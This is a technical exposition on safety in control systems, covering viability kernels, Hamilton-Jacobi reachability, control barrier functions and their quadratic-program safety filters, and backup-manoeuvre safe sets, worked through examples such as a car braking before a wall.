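When a system has finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel exactly. Start with the constraint set K₀. In each round, delete every state that has no move into the set that remains:

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ with at least one move into Kₙ.

Stop when a round deletes nothing. Take a system with seven states, of which only state 7 violates the limit, and the following moves:

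- from 1: stay at 1 or go to 2
- from 2: go to 1 or 3
- from 3: go to 4 or 5
- from 4: stay at 4
- from 5: go to 6
- from 6: go to 7
- from 7: go to 1

K₀ contains states 1 to 6. The first round deletes state 6, whose only move leads to the violation. The second deletes state 5, whose only move leads to 6. The third deletes nothing, because state 3 has lost one of its two moves but can still go to 4. The kernel is {1, 2, 3, 4}.

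Each Kₙ contains exactly the states from which the limit can hold for at least n more steps. State 5 is in K₁, so a controller that checks only one step ahead detects no problem there. Similarly, the car at 30 metres can stay within the limit for only two seconds. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the deletions to state-action pairs, which also identifies the safe actions. In the example, this keeps state 3 but deletes the move from 3 to 5.

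Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, note that the procedure always stops when the system has finitely many states, because each round either removes a state or is the last. To apply it to a continuous system, they replace the state space with a grid and divide time into short steps. A trajectory seldom lands exactly on a grid point, so they enlarge the set of possible next states by a small ball. They prove that the result converges to the true kernel as the grid spacing and the time step shrink to zero at suitable rates.

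In one test case, a point must stay in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The drift pushes it away from the centre at a speed equal to its distance from the centre, and the controller can push it in any direction at any speed up to c. If c = 0.5, the viability kernel is the disc of radius 0.5 around the centre, because beyond that distance the drift is stronger than the control. A point that starts at (0.6, 0) is 0.4 from the nearest side, but it leaves the square within about 1.6 units of time, whatever the controller does.

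Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, warn that this method approximates the kernel from the outside. On a finite grid, the result generally includes some states from which the system cannot be kept safe, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety guarantee. The number of grid points also grows very fast with the number of state variables.

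### The best achievable margin

Membership of the kernel is a yes-or-no matter. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control and game theory, replaces it with a number. The function c(x) that defines the constraint set now serves as a margin function. The value of a state is the best that any choice of inputs can do for the smallest margin from now on:

V(x) = max over inputs of (min over t ≥ 0 of c(x(t))).

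If some input achieves this maximum, the kernel is the set where V(x) ≥ 0. For the car, with c = d, the smallest future distance under full braking is the distance at which it stops. So V = d − v²/10 when the car is approaching, and V = d when it is at rest or backing away. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, V = 10. At 30 metres and the same speed, V = −10, so the car would need 10 more metres to stop in time.

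In a system that moves in steps, the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one later, whichever is lower. Hence

V(x) = min{c(x), max over u of V(F(x, u))}.

One can start with V = c and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. If c is +1 at permitted states and −1 at violations, this repeats the deletion procedure, with each deleted state changing from +1 to −1. The continuous version is a partial differential equation,

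min{c(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)} = 0.

It means that V never exceeds the present margin. Where V is below the present margin, the smallest margin is still to come, and the best input keeps V constant. The car's V satisfies this condition. While the car approaches the wall, c − V = v²/10 is positive, and the second term, the largest value of −v(1 + u/5), is zero, reached at full braking. When the car backs away, c − V is zero and the second term is −v, which is positive.

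This equation can have other solutions. On the region d ≥ 0, for example, the constant V = −1 also satisfies it, because c − V is positive there and the gradient is zero. Choi and colleagues list this as a weakness of the infinite-horizon version, along with possible jumps in V. One remedy is to multiply later margins by e^(−γt) for some γ > 0, which gives a unique, continuous solution. But for a bounded margin function the discounted value is zero everywhere in the kernel, so it no longer measures the remaining margin.

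### A disturbance that plays against the controller

Worn brakes or a sloping road can change the car's acceleration from u, which the controller chooses, to u + w, where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. In the worst case, w = 1, full braking decelerates the car at only 4 metres per second squared, and the condition for v > 0 becomes d ≥ v²/8. At 20 metres per second, the required distance is 50 metres. A car 45 metres away at that speed is in the ordinary kernel but not in this one, which control theorists call the robust viability kernel.

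Treating the disturbance as an opponent turns the calculation into a game, and the rules must specify what each player knows. Consider a point on a line with dx/dt = u·w, where the control u and the disturbance w can each be −1 or +1 and x must stay between −1 and 1. If the disturbance sees u before choosing w, it can always make the product +1 and drive the point out, so the kernel is empty. If the controller sees w before choosing u, it can always push the point back, so the kernel is the whole interval. In the car example, u and w add, so the order makes no difference.

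Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally gives the disturbance the advantage of reacting instantly to the controller's present input. But *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that the disturbance's action can depend only on what the controller has done so far. Under this kind of rule, called a non-anticipative strategy, if two input signals are the same up to some time, the disturbance's responses to them must also be the same up to that time. Without this restriction, a disturbance such as the slope of the road could depend on whether the driver will brake three seconds later.

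Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the value as

V(x) = inf over δ of (sup over u of the trajectory's score),

where δ is a non-anticipative strategy and, for safety, the score is the smallest margin along the trajectory. ("Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum, extended to cases where nothing quite attains them.) The order of the symbols is easy to misread, because the disturbance appears to commit itself first. What it commits to is a complete rule for reacting to u, so in effect it moves second. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the result as the worst-case safety margin under optimal play by both sides.

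The deletion procedure also has a game version. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) uses this kind of iteration for finite automata and for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, with examples from aircraft and automated highways. In the game version, each round keeps a state only if the controller has an input for which every response of the environment leads back into the remaining set. Suppose that the environment in the seven-state example can divert the move from 3 to 4 so that it ends at 5. The third round then deletes state 3. State 2 remains because it can still return to 1, and the robust kernel is {1, 2, 4}.

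The viability kernel depends on which disturbances the engineer allows for. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) requires a single strategy to work in every scenario in a given set, and studies how the kernel varies with that set. Adding scenarios can shrink the kernel but cannot enlarge it.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, correct earlier theorems about states where V is exactly zero. In their example, the state moves steadily towards a single forbidden point. The controller can push sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the disturbance can push only with strength exactly −1 or 1. By switching rapidly between the two, the disturbance can bring the state arbitrarily close to the point, so V is zero. Yet the controller can always avoid the point. It starts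 by not pushing, and because the disturbance is never zero, the state must at some moment be slightly off to one side. The controller then pushes fully towards that side, and the disturbance can at best cancel the push. The problem does not arise if the velocities that the disturbance can produce form a convex set and the failure set is closed. The researchers do not consider the issue an immediate concern for practitioners.

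### Reaching a target, and getting back

Staying within a limit is different from being able to reach a particular place. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some choice of inputs reaches the target in finite time, or by a given deadline if there is one. A reach-avoid set adds the condition that the system must respect the limit until it arrives. Aubin calls this second set the viable-capture basin. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues score a trajectory on the reach-avoid task by

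max over s of min{r(x(s)), min over τ ≤ s of c(x(τ))},

where r is positive inside the target. For each possible arrival time s, the inner part takes the lower of two numbers, how far the state is inside the target at s and the smallest safety margin up to s. The outer maximum picks the best arrival time. Nothing after that time affects the score.

In the seven-state example, let state 1 be the target.

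| State | Can respect the limit forever (kernel) | Can reach state 1 (capture basin) | Can reach state 1 within the limit (reach-avoid set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no |

State 4 is viable but cannot reach the target. States 5 and 6 can reach it, but only through the violation at 7. From state 3, the system can either go to 4 and stay within the limit forever, or get back to 1 by breaking the limit on the way. Kittel and colleagues call a similar choice the lake dilemma. In their version, the target is a region where the system needs no further management, and the alternative is to stay within the limits by managing it forever.

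A reach-avoid set need not lie inside the kernel either. The glider has an empty kernel, but if it travels 10 metres forward for every metre it sinks, it can reach any runway within 10 kilometres from a height of 1,000 metres. The emergency landing envelope of an aircraft without propulsion is such a set. According to Kittel and colleagues, every state in the reach-avoid set is viable if the target lies within the limits and the system can remain in the target forever.

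If a controller can make a move and then undo it without breaking the limit, the starting state is viable, because the controller can repeat that loop inside the constraint set forever. However, not every viable state has a reversible move of this kind. For example, state 3 is viable, but its move to 4 is permanent, and the only way back after moving to 5 is through the violation.

These distinctions matter in a climate model that Kittel and colleagues analyse. Its state consists of excess atmospheric carbon, yearly economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. Carbon must stay within 345 gigatonnes above the pre-industrial level, and output must be at least $40 trillion a year. One available policy cuts the economy's basic growth rate from 3% to 1.5%, and another makes renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels.

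Without renewables, the model's equilibrium at 3% growth has too much excess carbon, at 350 gigatonnes. At 1.5% it has 175 gigatonnes, but output is too low, at about $24 trillion. Neither rate is therefore acceptable permanently, but switching quickly between them has the effect of an intermediate rate. At 2.7%, the model gives 315 gigatonnes and about $44 trillion, within both limits. States from which this switching can keep the model within those limits are viable, provided the switching continues.

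Kittel and colleagues call some of these states backwaters. From a backwater, even the strongest available tax and subsidy are too weak to ever bring the economy to the region where renewables have become so cheap that it stays within the limits without management. A backwater is therefore in the kernel but outside both the capture basin and the reach-avoid set of that region. An economy that drifts into a backwater from a state where it could still reach the region cannot return to that state, because from there it could go on to the region. The kernel does not distinguish backwaters from states that need no management. If the difference matters, it has to be added to the specification, for instance by requiring the system to stay in the reach-avoid set.

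### Operating on the edge

One objection to using the kernel as an operating envelope is that it includes states with no margin for error. A car 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is in the kernel, but it can avoid the wall only by braking immediately and perfectly. If the brakes engage a tenth of a second late, the car travels 2 metres before it starts to slow and hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. A common way of using the value function makes such situations more likely. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes the "least-restrictive" law, which leaves the original commands unchanged until V is close to zero and only then switches to the safe input. Under this law, a driver can keep accelerating almost until full braking is needed to avoid the wall.

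The usual reply is that the kernel separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones, and that any safety margin belongs in the limit or in the model. If the car must stay at least 5 metres from the wall, the new kernel for an approaching car is d ≥ 5 + v²/10, which is 45 metres at 20 metres per second. If it must tolerate the disturbance described above, the condition is d ≥ v²/8. The first condition adds a fixed 5 metres to the braking distance of v²/10, while the second adds a margin that grows with speed. At 5 metres per second they require 7.5 and about 3.1 metres respectively, and at 30 they require 95 and 112.5. A fixed margin allows for error in the distance sensor, and the second condition allows for weak brakes. For a reaction delay of T seconds, the condition is d ≥ vT + v²/10.

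A safety margin requires shrinking the constraint set and then recomputing the kernel. Adding the condition d ≥ 5 to the old kernel does not work. A car 5 metres away at 5 metres per second meets that condition and is in the old kernel, since it needs only 2.5 metres to stop, but an instant later it is closer than 5 metres whatever the driver does. For distance margins like this one, the value function V makes the recomputation unnecessary. The states with V ≥ 5 are those from which the car can stay at least 5 metres away forever, so they form the new kernel.

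A large enough margin can also eliminate the whole envelope. In Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre's square, where the control speed is 0.5, adding a disturbance of speed up to 0.3 reduces the disc's radius from 0.5 to 0.2. If the disturbance can exceed 0.5, no state is robustly viable, and a designer who insists on that margin needs a stronger actuator or a looser limit.

A larger margin moves the boundary, but a least-restrictive controller still does nothing until the state reaches it and then brakes fully. Control barrier functions address this by also restricting the inputs inside the set. Choi and colleagues observe that the state then slows smoothly as it approaches the boundary.

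## Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts the inputs inside the set by limiting how fast the state may approach the boundary.

### The definition

As before, let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0, and let D be a region that contains C. Ames and colleagues call h a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state x in D, some admissible input u satisfies

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

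The designer chooses α, which must be an extended class K function, meaning that it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant. If we also call that constant α, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh.

On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition is the same as Nagumo's, so h must not fall. Inside the set, h may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does. With α(h) = 0.5h per second, h may fall at up to 10 per second when it is 20, and at up to 1 per second when it is 2. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h must rise.

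Wieland and Allgöwer's 2007 version effectively required dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state, which Ames and colleagues consider stronger than necessary. For the car's kernel function h = d − v²/10, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5) when the car is approaching the wall. This is nonnegative only if u = −5, so the older condition would make the car brake fully even with a kilometre to spare.

### What the condition guarantees

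Suppose that a controller satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment. Then

d(e^(αt)h)/dt = e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0,

so e^(αt)h never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, so C is forward invariant. For a nonlinear α, this follows from comparing h with the solution y of dy/dt = −α(y) that starts from the same value. The solution y cannot cross from positive to negative, because its rate of change is zero at y = 0 and positive for y < 0. Since h cannot fall below y, h also stays nonnegative.

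The theorem also assumes that the controller is Lipschitz continuous and that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) omits the second assumption, although its proof relies on it, as Ames and colleagues point out in their later survey. The earlier example h = x³ with dx/dt = −1 shows why the gradient assumption matters. With α(h) = 3h^(2/3), the condition holds at every state in the set x ≥ 0, yet the state leaves the set. Checking the condition slightly outside the set would reveal the problem, since h falls there when it should rise.

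If the condition holds in an open region D around C, the controller also brings the state back after a small violation. For example, the car might have a speed limit of 30 metres per second, with h = 30 − v and α = 0.5. At 34 metres per second, h is −4 and the condition is −u ≥ 2, so the car must brake at no less than 2 metres per second squared. The excess speed after t seconds is then at most 4e^(−t/2). The brakes can meet this requirement at speeds up to 40 metres per second. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove in general that C is asymptotically stable if C is compact or every solution exists for all time. Ames and colleagues consider this useful in practice because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the set.

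The car's kernel function offers no such protection. If the car is too close to stop, even full braking only keeps h constant, so h is a CBF on the kernel but not on any larger region that includes such states. Any viability kernel has the same problem, because a state that could return to the kernel without violating the limit would already belong to it. The attraction property therefore requires choosing a smaller set and keeping some braking power in reserve.

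Conversely, if C is compact, the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary of C, and some controller makes C forward invariant, then h is a CBF on C. The proof uses the fastest rate at which h falls under that controller among the states where 0 ≤ h ≤ r, for each r ≥ 0. Compactness ensures that this rate is finite, and Nagumo's theorem ensures that it is at most zero when r = 0. Any suitable α that is at least as large as this rate for every r ≥ 0 satisfies the definition.

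Without compactness the converse can fail. Ames, Xu and colleagues give an example with dx₁/dt = −x₂/2, dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁³ and h = x₂ − x₁², so that dh/dt = 1 + x₁h. On the boundary, where h = 0, this rate is 1, so the set is invariant. But where h = 1 the rate is 1 + x₁, which has no lower bound, so no finite value of α(1) is large enough.

### The safety filter

Let k(x) be the input that the nominal controller, the one built for the task, proposes. A safety filter replaces it with the closest input that satisfies the CBF condition:

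minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

At a given state, everything in the constraint except u is a known number, so the constraint is linear in u. An optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues mention controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

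With a single constraint and no limits on u, the solution has a formula. Let a(x) = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), which measures how strongly each input affects h, and let

s(x) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)k(x)) + α(h(x)),

which is nonnegative exactly when the proposed input satisfies the condition. The permitted inputs are those with a · (u − k) ≥ −s. They form a half-space, and the shortest way into it from k is along a. Hence

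u = k(x) + max(0, −s(x)) a(x)/‖a(x)‖².

If a is zero, the input has no effect on h, but the definition of a CBF guarantees that s ≥ 0 in this case, so the filter makes no change.

For example, suppose a point moves in a plane with whatever velocity u the controller chooses, so dx/dt = u. It has to reach the origin, and the nominal controller proposes u = −x. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its centre at (0, 3). Let h be half the squared distance from that centre minus half of 1.5², and take α = 1. At (1, 5), h is 1.375 and its gradient is (1, 2). The proposed velocity (−1, −5) would change h at a rate of −11, but the condition requires a rate of at least −1.375. Dividing the shortfall of 9.625 by the gradient's squared length, 5, gives a correction of 1.925 × (1, 2), so the filtered velocity is (0.925, −1.15). The point still moves downwards, but more slowly, and it now also moves sideways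 away from the obstacle.

The filter must vary smoothly enough with the state for the invariance theorem to apply. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions under which the solution of such a program is Lipschitz continuous. Ames, Xu and colleagues warn that their continuity result does not cover programs with added limits on the input.

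### The car with a filter

For the approaching car, the condition −v(1 + u/5) ≥ −αh rearranges to

u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

The filter applies the lower of the driver's command and this cap. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second, h = 60 − 40 = 20. With α = 0.5 the cap is −2.5, so the car must brake at half strength or more. With α = 1 the cap is 0, so the driver may hold the speed but not increase it. At h = 0 the cap is −5 for every α, which is the most the brakes can deliver. The cap is never lower than that inside the kernel, so the brakes can always meet it.

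Suppose the driver tries to hold 20 metres per second all the way to the wall. The filter starts to brake when the cap reaches zero, at a distance of 40 + 20/α metres. This is 240 metres for α = 0.1, 80 for α = 0.5, 60 for α = 1 and 44 for α = 5. With α = 0.5, the braking builds up over about four and a half seconds to roughly 3.7 metres per second squared and then eases off. The least-restrictive law, which a very large α approximates, would not intervene until 40 metres and would then brake at the full 5 metres per second squared.

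All these values of α keep the car from hitting the wall in the model, and the theory does not determine which to use. The choice affects comfort and the margin for error. A low value irritates the driver and slows the journey, while a high one relies on brakes that respond immediately and a sensor that measures distance accurately.

### Lyapunov functions, reciprocal barriers and penalties

A control Lyapunov function (CLF) V is the counterpart of a CBF for reaching a goal. It is a Lyapunov function for a system with inputs, which means that at every state some input makes V decrease at a rate of at least γ(V), where γ is another increasing function that is zero at zero. A CLF can also keep the system safe if the set V ≤ c lies inside the limits for some level c. But this makes every smaller set V ≤ c′ invariant too, so the state can never move away from the target, even temporarily, whereas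 a CBF leaves it free to move around inside C.

The two functions can appear in the same quadratic program. Ames, Xu and colleagues do this for adaptive cruise control, where a car should travel at 22 metres per second but must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. Their program requires (v − 22)² to fall, but includes a variable δ that relaxes this requirement and is penalised in the objective. The condition on following distance has no such variable, so the program cannot relax it. In simulation, the car reaches its desired speed when it can and otherwise settles to the speed of the vehicle in front. Without δ, the program would have no solution whenever the two requirements conflicted.

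The penalty on δ works like a penalty term in a reward, the score that a reinforcement learning system learns to maximise by trial and error. With a finite penalty, a violation can still be worth the risk. If a crash loses 1,000 points and a shortcut gains 2, taking the shortcut increases the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a crash by less than 0.2 percentage points. A CBF condition instead excludes unsafe inputs, however much reward they would bring. The advantage of a penalty is that the designer can apply it after a violation without a model of the dynamics, whereas a filter needs a model to calculate dh/dt beforehand.

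The first modern CBFs, introduced in 2014, were reciprocal barriers, which are functions such as B = 1/h that grow to infinity at the boundary. Their condition limits the growth of B, for instance dB/dt ≤ γ/B with γ > 0. Substituting B = 1/h gives dh/dt ≥ −γh³, so inside the set this barrier amounts to a CBF with a cubic α. Outside the set, a reciprocal barrier has no useful meaning and cannot guide the state back. Its unbounded values are also hard for a small onboard computer to handle. In their cruise control simulations, Ames, Xu and colleagues found that the form that uses h directly gave smoother inputs.

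### Getting stuck

The point can get stuck behind the obstacle and never reach the origin. If it starts at (0, 5), directly above the obstacle's centre, the nominal controller proposes a velocity straight down, and the filter can only slow it. The point approaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), where the filter cancels the proposed velocity. With the nominal controller u = −x, this happens only when the alignment is exact, because a point slightly to one side slides around the obstacle.

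*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that such a resting point can also attract nearby trajectories. The example keeps the same obstacle and uses a program that combines a CBF with a relaxed CLF, with V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), which penalises sideways displacement six times as heavily as vertical displacement. In the paper's simulations, even a trajectory that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reached the origin.

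The simple filter shows the mechanism. Suppose the nominal controller is u = −(6x₁, x₂), which moves the point straight down the slope of V, and the point is on the obstacle's edge, a small distance ε to the right of the top. The controller proposes a sideways velocity of −6ε, towards the top. The filter deflects the downward part of the velocity along the curved edge, which adds about +3ε sideways. The net sideways velocity is about −3ε, so the point returns to the top. With u = −x, the two contributions are −ε and about +3ε, so the net is about +2ε and the point slides away from the top.

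A point resting against the obstacle is consistent with the theorem because it satisfies h ≥ 0 forever, but it has lost liveness, as the parked car did. Reis and colleagues remove the resting points on the boundary by rotating V about the origin as the state approaches the obstacle, so that the slopes of V and h no longer line up. Their proof requires a convex h and inputs that can push the state in every direction. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for general control-affine systems and proposes another modified program. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies trajectories that circle forever or grow without bound, and finds stable unwanted equilibria even when the safe set is convex.

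A more basic remedy is to give the filter better proposals. Isaly (2023) notes in *Safe Control Design for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems Using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* that CBF controllers react only to the current state. Model predictive control plans further ahead by repeatedly optimising a predicted trajectory, but it takes more computation. Isaly describes a design that runs model predictive control at a low rate and a CBF controller at a higher rate.

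### Relative degree

The car's distance d does not work as a barrier function because the condition dd/dt ≥ −αd becomes v ≤ αd, which does not contain the input u. With α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition permits every input at 41 metres, including full throttle, and no input at 39 metres.

The relative degree of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it along the dynamics before the input appears. The relative degree of d is two, because its first derivative is −v and its second is −u. The relative degree of d − v²/10 is one while the car is moving towards the wall. Limits on position usually have relative degree two, because motors and brakes produce forces, which change velocity directly and position only through velocity.

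High-order CBFs deal with this by building a chain of functions. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, start with ψ₀ = h and define

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁),

continuing until the input appears. They then require the last function to be nonnegative. For relative degree two, ψ₂ ≥ 0 is the ordinary barrier condition for ψ₁, so ψ₁ stays nonnegative if it starts so. But ψ₁ ≥ 0 is the barrier condition for h, so h stays nonnegative too. The argument needs both functions to be nonnegative at the start. It therefore proves invariance only for the intersection of the sets ψ₀ ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0, a restriction that *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also stresses. When every α is linear, the result is an exponential CBF, an earlier construction.

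For the car with h = d and linear gains α₁ and α₂, the chain gives ψ₁ = α₁d − v, and the condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The input has appeared, and the set the formula is supposed to protect is d ≥ 0 and v ≤ α₁d.

### Input limits

If both gains are 0.5 and the car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, it is in the supposed safe set because 20 ≤ 0.5 × 45 = 22.5. The formula requires u ≤ 0.25 × 45 − 20 = −8.75, but the brakes can only reach −5, so the quadratic program has no solution. The car can still stop before the wall, because it needs only 40 metres.

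The set also contains states from which the car cannot stop in time. At a distance of 60 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second, the car satisfies v ≤ 0.5d but needs 90 metres to stop. The formula requires braking at 15 metres per second squared, three times the car's maximum. Its derivation is correct for a car with unlimited braking, but the set it describes is not safe for this car.

Smaller gains fix this. On the edge of the set, where v = α₁d, the required braking is α₁v, regardless of α₂. If the car never exceeds 20 metres per second, α₁ must therefore be at most 0.25 to stay within the braking limit. At that speed, the corrected set requires 80 metres of room, twice the stopping distance, so it excludes the state at 45 metres even though the car could still stop in time. The function d − v²/10 avoids this loss because it accounts for the braking limit directly.

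A function of the right form is therefore only a candidate CBF until the designer has checked that some *admissible* input satisfies the condition at every state. Cohen and colleagues note that this check is difficult for high-order conditions. In 2016, Ames, Xu and colleagues described designing CBFs for higher relative degree with bounded inputs as an open question. In *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021), Breeden and Panagou still considered it open except for specific systems, and offered methods for a broader class.

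Xiao and Belta scale the functions in the chain by a factor p and reduce p until the conflict disappears. They simulate a car that starts at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 13.89 metres per second. The car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres, and its braking is limited to 0.4 times gravity. It stays within the braking limit with linear functions at p = 1 and with quadratic functions at p = 0.02. After 20 seconds, the car with linear functions is less than a millimetre from the minimum gap, while the car with quadratic functions is still 13 metres from it. With square-root functions and p = 1, the filter restricts the car from the start and keeps it from reaching its desired speed. Each run begins from a single state, so the simulations show that scaling by p can resolve the conflict but do not prove that it does so throughout the set.

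The alternative is to derive h from the actuator limit, as with the car's stopping distance. Ames, Xu and colleagues do so for lane keeping, where a car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre and its lateral acceleration may not exceed 0.3 times gravity. If y is its displacement to the right and w its speed in that direction, then for a car drifting right

h = 0.9 − y − w²/(2 × 0.3g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drift of 1 metre per second takes about 0.17 metres to stop, so full correction must begin by the time the car is 0.73 metres from the centre. For cruise control they subtract from the current gap the largest reduction in headway that could occur if both cars braked at their limits. Their first version, without force limits, exceeded the intended comfort bounds on acceleration. The version with the new barrier respected them and started braking earlier.

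### Filters that act in steps

The continuous condition can fail when a digital controller computes an input and holds it for a short interval before computing the next. Suppose α = 20 and a car is 40.5 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, so that h = 0.5. The cap on acceleration is −2.5 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at that rate for a tenth of a second, it is then 38.51 metres from the wall and moving at 19.75 metres per second. It now needs 39.01 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable.

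For a system with steps, x(next) = F(x, u), the corresponding condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Applying the condition n times gives h ≥ (1 − γ)ⁿh(0), the discrete version of the exponential bound. If γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be in the set, and smaller values of γ slow the approach to the boundary. A continuous bound with constant α corresponds to γ = 1 − e^(−αΔt) for steps of length Δt. In the example, even γ = 1 requires the car to brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared instead of 2.5.

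The discrete-time condition makes the optimisation problem harder. The car's next speed is v + uΔt, and h contains the square of that speed, so the condition is no longer linear in u and the filter is no longer a quadratic program. The condition also applies only at the time steps, so safety between them requires a separate argument or a margin.

### Several limits at once

Most machines have more than one limit, and a designer can add a CBF condition for each to the same program. Even if each condition can be satisfied alone, there may be no input that satisfies all of them. Suppose a truck follows the car with almost no gap, at the same speed, and cannot brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. To avoid being hit from behind, the car must not brake harder than that either. But at 60 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the wall filter with α = 0.5 requires braking of at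 least 2.5 metres per second squared, so no input satisfies both conditions.

If the car had begun to brake at 100 metres, a deceleration of 2 would have been enough to stop both vehicles in time. The joint safe set exists, but it is smaller than the intersection of the two separate safe sets. Raising α would only delay the conflict, because the car would still be too close to the wall to stop gently.

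Isaly argues that designers should verify before deployment that the conditions can all be satisfied at once at every state in the set. An existing tool can test one state at a time, but the set contains infinitely many. Isaly's method uses sums of squares to cover them all, but the constraints must be polynomial. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) instead adds a constraint that keeps the system away from states where the program would have no solution.

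Many implementations instead add slack variables, like the δ in the cruise control program, to the safety conditions themselves. The program then always has a solution, but Isaly points out that the safety guarantee is lost. One variant allows slack in the interior of the set but not on its boundary. This preserves invariance as long as the conditions on the boundary can all be satisfied at once, but the state can reach the boundary at high speed and need an abrupt correction.

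## Backup manoeuvres and the F-16 flight tests

For every state in the safe set, a safety filter needs an admissible input that satisfies its conditions. This is hard to verify when actuators have limits or when several safety limits apply at once. Engineers can avoid the problem by choosing a backup controller (a fixed fallback policy, such as braking to a stop) and treating a state as safe only if that policy would succeed from there.

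### The implicit safe set

The method starts from a small set of states within the limits, called the backup set, which the backup controller makes forward invariant. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) notes that a small invariant set is typically much easier to find than a large one. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a ground vehicle at rest, an aircraft circling in a safe place and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

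Let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches after t seconds if it starts at x and follows the backup controller. The implicit safe set contains every state x from which this manoeuvre respects the limits for T seconds and ends in the backup set. The time T is called the horizon. If c is nonnegative within the limits and b is nonnegative in the backup set, the implicit safe set is where H(x) ≥ 0, with

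H(x) = min{b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of c(φ(t, x))}.

The set is "implicit" because its boundary usually has no formula. A computer tests a state by simulating the backup manoeuvre from it, which avoids computing the viability kernel.

In the example of the car and the wall, the backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared when the speed v is above 5 metres per second, and at v metres per second squared below that. The set with 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 and d ≥ v can serve as the backup set, since an earlier section showed that it is forward invariant under u = −v. A car at 20 metres per second takes 3 seconds and 37.5 metres to slow to 5 metres per second, and must then be at least 5 metres from the wall to be in the backup set. With T = 3, the car is therefore in the implicit safe set if it starts at least 42.5 metres from the wall, whereas the kernel requires 40 metres.

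Thomas Gurriet and colleagues proposed this construction in 2018, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that the set is controlled invariant. Suppose that x is in the set and the system follows the backup controller for s seconds, where s is less than T. From the new state, the next T seconds of the manoeuvre are the rest of the original T seconds, which respects the limits, followed by s more seconds that begin in the backup set. The system cannot leave the backup set during those s seconds, so it continues to respect the limits and ends in the backup set. The new state is therefore also in the implicit safe set. Since this holds at every moment, the backup controller makes the set forward invariant.

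The construction also handles conflicts between limits, because a single manoeuvre has to respect all of them. In the example with the truck close behind the car, the backup controller must never brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. If it brakes at that rate until the speed falls to 2 metres per second and then eases off as before, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can avoid both the wall and the truck by starting the manoeuvre 101 metres from the wall.

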